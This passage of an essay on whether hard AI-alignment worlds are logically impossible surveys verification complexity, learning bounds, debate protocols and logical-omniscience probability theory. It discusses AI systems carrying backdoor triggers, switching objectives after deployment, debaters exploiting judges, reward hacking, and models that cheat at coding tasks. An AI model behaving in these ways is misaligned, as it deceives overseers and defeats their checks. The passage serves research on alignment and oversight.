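The theoretical results are worse for transformers, the architecture that language models use. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer in which each position in a text attends to only one other position. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If "accepting" a text means responding to it with a forbidden action, this is a basic question about safety.

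The reason is that a small transformer can count to very large numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct a transformer for each number n, with a size that grows only polynomially with n. The shortest text that the nth transformer accepts has at least 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> symbols, which is more than 10<sup>308</sup> for n = 10.

Nobody will type such a text, and no model with a limited context window could read it. If the checker only has to consider texts of a practical length, the problem is in NP, because anyone who finds a text that triggers a forbidden action can confirm it by running the model. Bergsträßer and colleagues propose looking for classes of transformers that can't contain such large counters, and they prove a smaller upper bound on the difficulty for transformers with certain restrictions on attention. But they acknowledge that practical verification of transformers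 remains "largely out of reach", despite a decade of progress with simpler networks. So the theorem doesn't exclude a world where developers can verify their language models, though they can't yet.

### What passing tests can prove

Developers mostly test their systems instead of proving things about them. For any finite set of tests, one can write a program that passes them all by looking up the right answers in a table and misbehaves on every other input. Gumbau Mezquita extends this to a system that changes as tests are added, so that it always passes the current set but fails just beyond it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues in statistical terms that tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class of systems that behave alike under test, which more tests of the same kind cannot distinguish.

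These arguments exclude a world where good results on a finite test, with no other information, prove good behaviour on unlimited inputs. Agarwal tries to extend the argument to every fast checker, claiming that no checker can be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time) all at once.

Agarwal gives the example of a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A checker that tests no input in that range gets identical answers from both. To be sound, it must reject both, so it isn't complete.

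But a checker that can read the system's weights can see that θ = 0.04. Agarwal's definitions give the checker access to the whole system, while the proof assumes that it learns only from the outputs. Even using only outputs, a single test at x = 0.05 returns 1 whenever θ is below 0.05, which leaves only the case of exactly 0.05 in doubt. Real models have no such test, and nobody can yet read the relevant facts from their weights. The argument is a good reason to distrust testing from the outside, but it can't rule out better ways of inspecting a model's internals.

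Agarwal also shows that a checker can have any two of these properties. A checker that always reports "aligned" is fast and complete, though useless. Algorithms like the one in *Reluplex* are sound and complete for limited questions but may take exponential time. Other tools are fast and sound but certify behaviour only over a limited range of inputs. A fast, sound checker that rejects many aligned systems might be enough for developers if they can build a useful system that it accepts. No theorem about universal checkers rules out a world where alignment is easy in this way.

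Random tests can put an upper bound on how often a system is likely to fail. But *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research must limit the worst outcomes, so the 0.1 percent of cases that failed are more informative than a score of 99.9 percent. If one input in a million leads to disaster, a thousand random tests have a 99.9 percent chance of missing it.

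### "The Alignment Trap"

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the most sweeping claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", and offers five mathematical "pillars" in support. If that were right, and alignment meant what Yao means by safety, every easy world that relies on machine learning would contain a contradiction.

Yao makes four assumptions. The first is that systems are flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. The second is that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause a catastrophe on any input. The third is that risk never falls as the error rate rises. The fourth is that society tolerates less error as systems become more capable, so that the acceptable rate approaches zero. The second and fourth assumptions make this an argument about perfect or nearly perfect safety.

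Yao's central argument, the Enumeration Paradox, begins with the claim that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behaviour. Yao argues that teaching a system a rule requires comprehensive examples, which people could produce only if they already knew the whole rule. But learning doesn't require comprehensive examples. Where the conditions of the theorem about k possible rules hold, a limited number of examples is enough to make errors rare, however many inputs there are. Rare errors still fall short of perfect safety, but this case shows that the paradox isn't a true contradiction, which would have to hold in every case.

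Yao's result about checking is sounder. From any logical formula with m yes-or-no variables, one can build a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and deciding whether this holds is a standard coNP-complete problem. A formula that isn't always true may fail on just one of the 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so the proof covers only error tolerances below 2<sup>−m</sup>. Yao expects society to tolerate at most one error in a billion and considers this standard infeasible to check. But the proof no longer covers that standard once m reaches 30, and m would be much larger for the very capable systems that worry Yao. If the tests resemble real use, about three billion random tests without a failure would support an error rate of at most one in a billion with 95 percent confidence.

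Another central claim is that safe systems have "measure zero", which means that a randomly chosen set of weights has zero probability of being safe. Yao defines a safety margin, counts a system as safe if its margin is at least ε, and assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. But if a system's margin is above ε, continuity implies that the system stays safe under any small enough change to its weights. It is therefore surrounded by a region of safe systems, which has positive measure. Yao claims that a small change to the weights can always take the margin below ε, which contradicts the continuity assumption.

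Yao's own simulation doesn't fit the claim that safe policies have measure zero either. It sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372 percent) had a hazard probability below the threshold of 0.01. Safe policies are rare by this looser standard, but if they had measure zero, a random sample would almost certainly contain none. Two more of Yao's results depend on the same claim. One is that learning from finite data can't reach a safe system. The other is that training paths never meet the safe set, for which Yao adds an even stronger assumption about how thin the set is.

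Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them can align. One counterexample is a technique that replaces every policy with one that always gives a safe default answer. This technique aligns everything, though it makes every system useless, and Yao's proof assumes that such a safe policy exists.

If P ≠ NP, it is infeasible to check exactly for nearly perfect safety in every sufficiently flexible system. This limits what can be checked, but it doesn't make the idea of an aligned system contradictory. Later in the paper, Yao describes the results as "not a declaration of impossibility".

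### A limit on alignment itself

One result concerns how hard alignment is to achieve, not just how hard it is to check. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some of them human, who must agree on M objectives to within a small error ε, with a small probability δ of failure allowed. Once M or N is large enough, the agents must communicate a substantial amount, however much computing power they have. This excludes easy worlds in which a system learns a vast list of values from a vast number of people with hardly any exchange of information.

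The theorem leaves open worlds where alignment is easy because the target is smaller. The same work presents algorithms that reach agreement, and it recommends using fewer objectives or ranking them, because encoding "all human values" is intractable. The theorem is a bound on communication, so it holds whether or not P = NP. But it applies to alignment defined as agreement on objectives, and a system could pass a narrower test such as T without agreeing with everyone about everything.

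### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

Results such as NP-completeness describe how the computation needed in the worst case grows as problems get larger. They don't imply that any particular network is hard to check. Yao anticipates the objection that checking AI might be like Quicksort, a popular sorting method that is slow in the worst case but fast on average. Yao answers that a very capable system with the wrong goals would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so the worst case is what matters.

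This is a good argument about inputs, because an average over ordinary situations offers little reassurance when an adversary, whether a hacker or the system itself, picks the situation. But the complexity theorems also take the worst case over systems, and developers have some control over which system they build. The checker in the aircraft example had to allow for every input within its limits, and it could do so because the networks were manageable.

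Developers don't choose the finished weights directly, though, and training might produce a system that is hard to check. Yao describes a system that turns dangerous only when it receives a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the danger would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. Someone would have to build in that trigger, or training would have to produce something like it. How likely that is depends on the training process, and a theorem about the worst possible system can't determine it.

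The exclusions also differ in certainty. Rice's and Trakhtenbrot's theorems don't depend on any unproved assumption. The main result of Bergsträßer and colleagues doesn't either, because EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. The claim that such checking takes double exponential time (a number of steps like 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup>) does depend on further assumptions. The PSPACE-hardness result rules out fast checking only if P ≠ PSPACE, and Yao's secret key hides the danger only if the cryptography is secure.

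A polynomial-time method that always answers the *Reluplex* question correctly for ReLU networks exists if and only if P = NP. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP should therefore have a credence of 0.05 that such a method exists, even after checking every line of the NP-completeness proof. If P ≠ NP, all of that 0.05 goes to impossible worlds.

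## Which hard worlds could be logically impossible

Showing that a hard world is logically impossible requires a positive theorem, one that guarantees success under stated conditions. Such a theorem rules out only hard worlds that are described as meeting all of its conditions and still failing. Several theorems about existence, learning and oversight are candidates, but most have at least one condition that a hard world could easily fail to meet.

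### Systems that exist

In the bleakest hard world, level 10 on the scale of difficulty, aligned superintelligence is impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues argue in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025, the journal version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*) that infinitely many provably aligned systems exist. They assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. Developers start with a few components that provably satisfy the judge and combine them only through operations that preserve this property. Every system they build this way is aligned, even though Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs.

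The simplest construction is a filter. The judge checks each output of a model, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a dummy output that the judge accepts. Melo and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat. The raw output could be any number, so engineers add a function that forces it into the range between 0 and 1.

The filter works for any model that halts, including one that has learned nothing and always gets the dummy output. Melo and colleagues count programs that halt immediately as trivially safe. Their proof therefore rules out a world with no harmless programs, which pessimists don't worry about.

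Even when the target requires capability, as the test T does, it is still easy to show that some program could meet it. If every situation in T has at least one acceptable response, a program can pass T by looking up a response for each situation in a table. So a world where nothing could pass is logically impossible for any finite target of this kind. A target that both requires and forbids the same answer is different, since no system in any world can meet it. But the table, like T itself, would be far too large for any computer to store.

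An aligned system of a practical size might also exist without anyone being able to find it. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show, with practically no risk of error, that a 600-digit number isn't prime, so the number must have smaller factors. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such numbers in general, and the RSA cryptosystem relies on this. Similarly, some method within a given budget might produce an aligned system, but developers might never find that method.

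Melo and colleagues also claim that alignment becomes decidable for systems that always halt. This is right for a network whose inputs have a fixed length of L bits, because one can run the judge on all 2<sup>L</sup> inputs, though the paper acknowledges that doing so is intractable. Without a limit on input size, halting isn't enough. For any program M, one can write a second program that reads a number n, runs M for n steps, and gives a forbidden answer if M has stopped by then and an acceptable answer otherwise. The second program always halts, but it is aligned only if M never halts, so a checker for such programs would solve the halting problem.

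The guarantee is harder to keep for agents, because a language model that stops after a fixed number of words can run inside an outer loop that may never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state, or a utility function whose penalties grow over time until they exceed any possible reward. The counter works for any agent, but the utility function works only if the agent pursues the goal its builders wrote down, which is what they wanted to guarantee in the first place. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues that any formal system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. That claim applies to idealised machines, not to an agent with limited memory and a counter. But as Melo and colleagues point out, decidability doesn't ensure alignment, since a check can also show that a system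 is misaligned.

### Learning from examples

Theorems about learning come closer to what developers need, because they concern methods for finding a system. The standard bound for a learner that fits its data can also be written as a number of examples. In the form given by Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, the learner needs

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. Here |H| is the number of possible rules, ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it.

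The proof starts with a rule whose error rate is above ε. Such a rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εm</sup>. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |H|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the formula. Slides from the University of Wisconsin credit it to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues.

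Suppose each rule is a string of 100 bits, so there are 2<sup>100</sup> rules, or more than a million trillion trillion. For an error rate of 1 percent and a failure probability of 1 percent, the learner needs 100 × (69.3 + 4.6), or about 7,392 examples. This is far smaller than the number of rules because the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of |H|. By the same calculation, a model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would need nearly 8 trillion examples.

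The theorem rules out worlds where a learner that trains on 7,392 examples is likely to end up with a rule that is wrong a tenth of the time. It doesn't rule out a world where this happens, because it limits only probabilities and the sample could be extremely unlucky. The same proof shows that the probability of such a sample is below 1 in 10<sup>308</sup>, though it is not zero.

The theorem also doesn't rule out some hard worlds, such as those where failures are rare but disastrous. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion takes about 74 billion examples, even when the rules are only 100 bits long.

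The inputs can also come from a new source, which breaks a condition stated explicitly in lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science. Melo and colleagues describe a worrying version of this, in which a large model does what people want during training and switches to a different objective after release.

The labels may also be wrong. Notes from the University of Illinois define a rule's consistency in terms of *correctly* labelled examples. If the people who rate answers reliably approve of flattering falsehoods, a learner that fits their ratings perfectly will learn to produce them. The theorem then guarantees that the learner comes close to the raters' rule, which isn't the one the developers intended.

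Even a better theorem could not do without such conditions entirely, because the no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learning algorithm fails on at least one distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof. Suppose we label each of N possible inputs by tossing a coin and show the learner at most half of them. The labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, so it gets half of the rest wrong on average, and its overall error rate averages at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give it an average error rate of at least 1/4. Notes from the University of British Columbia derive from this that its error rate on that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though a perfect rule exists.

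This is compatible with the positive theorem. Since all 2<sup>N</sup> labellings are possible, ln |H| is about 0.69N, so an error rate of 1/8 would take more than 5.5N examples, but the learner gets at most 0.5N.

The no-free-lunch theorem also doesn't refute L, the statement in the four-case example that the learning rule recovers the intended behaviour whenever the data determine it. Coin tosses leave the unseen labels undetermined, so L doesn't apply to them. The theorem shows that mathematics can't guarantee D, the statement that the data determine the intended behaviour. Other notes from UBC connect this with the problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume: without assumptions about the world, all algorithms do equally well on average. So no theorem about learning can exclude hard worlds in which the data lack the necessary information.

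### Oversight by debate

Researchers hope to get better labels through debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They proved that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with only polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. Real AI systems don't, so later work has tried to relax this assumption.

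Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved a version in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time. One debater writes out every step of a computation, including its predictions of any human judgements the computation depends on. The other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

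This rules out hard worlds where the conditions hold and oversight fails only because nobody has time to read everything an AI produces. One condition is that a sufficiently patient person could have checked the whole record. Another is that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately. If those judgements are partly random, the verdict also must not be too sensitive to them. When the probability of each human answer shifts slightly, the probability of the verdict may shift by at most K times as much. The number of judgements needed grows with K<sup>2</sup>.

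A constant number can also be large. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge would have to collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. A more careful proof would presumably reduce this number.

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, so other forms of debate break a claim into subclaims and examine only one, repeating this until the question is simple enough for a person to judge. A dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose it claims that the 600-digit number is prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater has to pick an interval to challenge and will probably pick a wrong one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has arisen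 in experiments.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of debate so that a debater no longer benefits from hiding a flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into q subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, and Alice earns rewards by showing where his probabilities are too high or too low. If one subclaim is false but nobody can locate it, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. His estimate for any true subclaim Alice picks is then off by only 1/q, so she gains little.

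An honest Alice can do well only if she can answer all the subquestions and her argument is ρ-stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subanswer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. If no available argument is stable enough for the protocol, the protocol rejects true claims along with false ones.

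Stability isn't required when Alice is dishonest. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low using more computing power than she has. The gap could be large, because the bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

The first version of this theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability that each subanswer is wrong. Until the correction, anyone who ruled out a hard world based on the original preprint had no valid proof.

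*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the guarantee so that it holds for every question, not just on average. In its protocol, Bob can reject an argument as too sensitive, and otherwise he picks a subclaim at random. If Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support her when at most half do, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A random pick among her supposed supporters then exposes her with probability at least 1/4. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, one false case could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50.

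When an argument has d levels of subclaims, this method catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>. Repeating it about ρ<sup>d</sup> times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, makes a miss very unlikely. For ρ = 4 and ten levels, ρ<sup>d</sup> is about a million, whereas checking everything would take nearly 10<sup>20</sup> judgements if each claim had 99 subclaims.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed breakdown into different final questions, a protocol that can only ask people questions and record their answers can't use substantially fewer than ρ<sup>d</sup> judgements. This result rules out easy worlds rather than hard ones. For example, a single-level legal argument in which all 1,000 steps are essential has ρ = 1,000, so such a protocol can't check it with substantially fewer than 1,000 judgements.

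The limit depends on debaters sometimes failing to find the flaw. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers all-powerful debaters again. For a circuit of about a trillion logic gates, the judge has to read only 43 bits, 40 to identify the disputed gate and three to check it. Unlike human judgement, the circuit is fully specified, but much of the reduction in reading comes from having a debater who can always point to the error.

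Debate also needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents protocols with a single untrusted AI. One kind of protocol works for computations whose result doesn't change when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The paper cites a 2025 proof that no such protocol can cover all computations that depend on human judgement or another black box.

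Most of these theorems describe good strategies in a game, but developers have to train systems to use those strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. The paper models training as a series of questions, with the debaters learning the judge's standards from the verdicts. In some cases, debaters who compete can't learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

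Lechner and colleagues also show that, for every d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds. In ordinary learning from a sequence of labelled examples, k wrong labels need not add many more than k mistakes in the long run. All of these theorems are therefore consistent with a hard world in which people judge debates correctly 99 percent of the time and the AI still learns badly.

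How well real judges do is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human and weaker AI judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries, and found that only the humans corrected their judgments through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate helped when a weaker AI judged a stronger one, but concludes that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, though success fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger.

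A guarantee can account for the judge's mistakes, as the one in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does. Its bounds depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly, and someone has to measure both rates.

### Could a superintelligence be misaligned at all?

A much bolder claim, sometimes called strong alignment by default, is that enough intelligence brings good values with it. If true, this would make a misaligned superintelligence impossible, perhaps even logically, and so rule out nearly all the hard worlds that people fear. The opposing view, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

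One argument for strong alignment by default starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A superintelligence would discover these facts, as it would discover mathematical facts. If fully understanding that an action is wrong gives an agent a motive not to do it, the superintelligence would behave well. The claim about motivation is the most doubtful step, since people often seem to know that something is wrong and do it anyway. A defender can reply that such people don't fully understand, but then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the claim.

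Defenders of orthogonality usually answer, following Hume, that reasoning shows how to reach an end but doesn't choose the end. A more concrete argument starts from an observation by Melo and colleagues that altering a program's outputs can make any halting program misaligned as easily as aligned. Suppose a superintelligence can work out which action would best serve any given goal. Someone could write an outer program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would produce the most paperclips, then carries out that action. The combined system would be about as capable as the original but would pursue paperclips.

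A good superintelligence might refuse to answer, which would block this construction but not the argument from tables. If every situation in a finite test has a response that is both competent and harmful, then a table of such responses exists, just as a table of acceptable ones does. One could still define superintelligence to require good values, but the dangerous system would be just as dangerous under another name.

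Anyone who defends strong alignment by default also has to specify which target the superintelligence would be aligned with. Two people can state targets that conflict in some situation, and whatever the system does there, it is misaligned with at least one of them. Someone who believes in moral facts can answer that the right target is the true morality, but that morality might not suit human beings. If pleasure were the only good, a system devoted to it might replace people with whatever feels pleasure most efficiently.

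The claim of logical impossibility therefore fails, at least if intelligence is defined by what a system can do. But the arguments for orthogonality have the same weakness as the proof that aligned systems exist. They show that some possible program is a misaligned superintelligence, but not that any realistic training would produce one. Someone could still hold that every practical method for training a superintelligence gives it good values. If that were a theorem, it would rule out many hard worlds.

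Nobody has proved anything like it, and experience with current models isn't encouraging. Li and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks then acted dishonestly and harmfully in unrelated settings. Defenders of the weaker claim would have to argue that good values appear only at higher ability, or only with better training methods.

### Looking for a contradiction

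To find out whether a particular hard world is impossible, one can proceed as follows.

1. State the target, the inputs and the exact kind of failure. Arbital's grades of difficulty include problems that are easy if people foresee them but don't force a general solution in early systems, and problems where feasible effort still leaves a worrying chance that the solution contains a "land mine". A theorem might exclude one of these and not the other.
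2. Look for a theorem whose conclusion is incompatible with the failure, and check whether the description includes every condition of the theorem.
3. If it does, derive the conclusion. The description is then contradictory, and the world is impossible.
4. If a condition is missing, try to construct a small example in which everything in the description is true. Failing to find a contradiction proves very little, but an example proves that there isn't one.

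In one hard world, the developers' learner chooses among 100-bit rules, one of which captures exactly the behaviour they intend. It trains on 7,392 correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the same source as the situations the system will face in use, and always finds a rule that fits them all. Yet each training run has an even chance of producing a system that misbehaves in one situation out of ten.

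This story is contradictory, although nothing in it sounds absurd and a pessimist might well give it some credence. It includes every condition of the learning bound, which implies that the chance of an error rate above 1 percent is at most 1 percent. But in the story, that chance is 50 percent or more.

In another version of the story, the failures come late. All the training examples date from before 2027, and each run has an even chance of producing a system that behaves well until the end of 2029 and then misbehaves in every situation. The learning bound doesn't apply to the later situations, because they don't come from the same source as the training examples. A small example shows that this version is consistent. Suppose only two rules fit the learner's data, "answer honestly" and "answer honestly until the end of 2029, then lie", and the learner picks between them by coin toss.

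A pessimist who gives up the world with common failures can move to the one with late failures by changing one assumption, so finding the contradiction in the first world may barely reduce her confidence that alignment is hard. But adding the details of the actual inputs can make a consistent story contradictory. If the developers' learning rule provably picks the shortest rule that fits the data, it will pick "answer honestly", which is shorter than the other candidate because it needs no date. A world with that learning rule, those two candidates and an even chance of late failure is therefore impossible.

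## Ordinary probability and doubt about mathematics

Before anyone points out the contradiction in a world like that, a careful pessimist might give it a credence of 0.1. Standard probability theory counts this as a mistake, however well hidden the contradiction is. The theory has three axioms, which Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, gives in roughly this form:

1. No claim has a probability below 0.
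2. Every logical truth has a probability of 1.
3. If logic rules out that two claims are both true, the probability that at least one is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Probabilism is the rule that a person's credences must obey these axioms.

Suppose that digit number 10<sup>100</sup> of π is odd. A long enough calculation would derive this from the axioms of arithmetic, so "if the axioms are true, the digit is odd" is a logical truth and must have a credence of 1. Anyone certain of the axioms must therefore be certain that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, they must be certain of that instead, and their credence in "odd" must be 0. Either way, probabilism rules out the credence of 0.5 that seemed sensible. This argument doesn't fix a credence for a claim that the axioms leave undecided, as the usual axioms of set theory do with the continuum hypothesis. Philosophers use the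 term "logical omniscience" for the certainty that probabilism requires.

The researcher in the four-case example also breaks the rule, because she gives a credence of 0.6 to L, the mathematical statement about the learning rule. Her credence of 0.7 that alignment is hard is therefore too high if L is true and too low if L is false, and she can't tell which is the case.

### Sure losses and needless inaccuracy

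Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave an argument for probabilism based on betting. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in a theorem. A bet that pays $1 if the theorem is true is worth $0.90 to her, so she will sell it for $0.95. But the theorem is true in every logically possible world, so in each of them she takes in $0.95, pays out $1 and loses $0.05. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The pessimist is open to one as well. With a credence of 0.1 that the impossible world is the actual one, she would pay $0.05 for a bet that pays $1 if it is, and she would lose that $0.05 in every logically possible world.

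A person can avoid such losses by never betting, but James Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument doesn't involve money. If a truth counts as 1 and a falsehood as 0, and the penalty for a credence is its squared distance from the right number, then a credence of 0.9 in the theorem has a penalty of 0.1<sup>2</sup>, or 0.01, while certainty has none. The theorem is true in every logically possible world, so certainty is more accurate in all of them.

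The penalty doesn't have to be the squared distance. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, requires only that it has no sudden jumps and that people expect a lower penalty for keeping their own credence than for switching to any other. Plain distance fails the second condition. Someone with a credence of 0.9 would expect a penalty of 0.18 for keeping it and only 0.10 for moving to 1, so she would have a reason to adopt a certainty she has no grounds for. With squared distance, she would expect 0.09 for keeping 0.9 and 0.10 for moving to 1.

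Dogramaci thinks the accuracy argument doesn't address the real issue, which is whether someone without a proof of a theorem is irrational to be unsure of it. Nobody disputes that a person who was certain of every theorem would have more accurate credences. But mathematicians had good reason to be less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles presented a proof, and for a while afterwards, because that first proof contained an error.

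### Savage's digit and Hacking's bets

Savage pointed out in 1967 that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π can obey the theory only by computing the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. No sum of money would be enough to compute digit number 10<sup>100</sup>. He suspected that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking would lead to paradox, but he couldn't show it.

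Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), responds to this difficulty by changing the bet so that it pays only when people find out the answer. The woman who sold her bet for $0.95 then loses nothing until somebody produces a proof. A bookmaker who already had the proof could still profit from her. But anyone who had peeked at Spiegelhalter's covered coin could profit from his audience in the same way, and the audience isn't irrational to call the coin 50–50. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Hacking would criticize a person's credences only if a bookmaker who knows no more than she does could exploit them.

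A drawback of the contract is that its prices may not match people's credences. Suppose both sides get their money back if nobody ever settles the question. The researcher gives L a credence of 0.6. She thinks a proof would be found with probability 0.2 if L is true, but a refutation with probability 0.6 if L is false, because a single counterexample is enough. She therefore expects a proof with probability 0.12 and a refutation with probability 0.24. Only a third of the settled cases end in a proof, so she should pay at most about $0.33 for a contract that pays $1 if L is proved, even though she thinks L is more likely true than false.

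Hacking's changes to the axioms don't depend on this contract. Under them, a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one, and she has to add her credences in two claims only if she knows the claims exclude each other. Learning a piece of mathematics then works like learning that it is raining. She drops the possibilities that conflict with what she learned and rescales her credences in the rest, as the researcher did with her four cases after a proof of L.

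### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Pettigrew develops Hacking's idea into a general theory. In both arguments for probabilism, a choice is irrational if some alternative is better in every world, so the conclusions depend on which worlds count. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to carry an umbrella on a day that happens to stay dry. Pettigrew thinks that counting all the logically possible worlds, and only those, is a milder version of the same mistake, because people would then be irrational for failing to see what only those who know more can see.

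He proposes to count the personally possible worlds, which are the ones that the person hasn't ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental process. A first-year student who has just learned to use truth tables may leave open a world where ((p → q) → p) → p is false, although the formula is a logical truth. She can grow more confident as she fills in each of the four rows, and she rules that world out when she completes the last one. (Philosophers disagree about what an impossible world is, but Pettigrew needs only that each world makes every claim the person considers either true or false.)

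The mathematics carries over because de Finetti's theorem holds for any set of worlds. Each world can be represented by a list with a 1 for every claim that is true in it and a 0 for every claim that is false. A person's credences avoid a Dutch book across those worlds if and only if they are a weighted average of the lists, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

If her credences are such an average, bets priced at those credences have an average gain of zero under the same weights, so they can't lose in every world. Otherwise, her credences lie outside the region that the lists span. A flat surface then separates them from that region, and its direction determines a set of bets that lose in every world. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the accuracy argument also rules out exactly the credences that are not such averages.

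For a single theorem, each logically possible world contributes the list "1". Every average of 1s is 1, so 1 is the only safe credence. An added world where the theorem is false contributes the list "0", and the averages of 0 and 1 include every number in between. The woman with a credence of 0.9 no longer faces a sure loss, because she keeps the $0.95 in the added world. Certainty is also no longer more accurate in every world, because its penalty in the added world is 1, while the penalty for her credence is 0.81.

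Pettigrew calls the resulting rule Personal Probabilism and illustrates it with a person considering three claims, A, B and C. C is "A or B", but at first she hasn't noticed any connection, so she leaves open all eight combinations of true and false.

| World | A | B | C | After she learns that C is "A or B" | After she learns that A and B exclude each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | open | ruled out |
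| 2 | true | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 3 | true | false | true | open | open |
| 4 | true | false | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 5 | false | true | true | open | open |
| 6 | false | true | false | ruled out | ruled out |
| 7 | false | false | true | ruled out | ruled out |
| 8 | false | false | false | open | open |

With eight worlds open, the rule allows any credences from 0 to 1. She may give A a credence of 0.8 and C only 0.3, even though A implies C. Once she learns what C means, four worlds remain. In these, C is true exactly when at least one of A and B is true, so her credence in C must be at least as high as her credence in each of them and no higher than the sum of the two. When she learns that A and B exclude each other, she rules out world 1 too, and her credence in C must equal the sum.

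In one of Pettigrew's examples, the person knows what C means and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The only weights that fit these credences are 2/12 for world 1, 1/12 for world 3, 6/12 for world 5 and 3/12 for world 8. If she learns from a truth table that A and B are not both true, she drops world 1 and multiplies the other weights by 12/10. Her new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in C.

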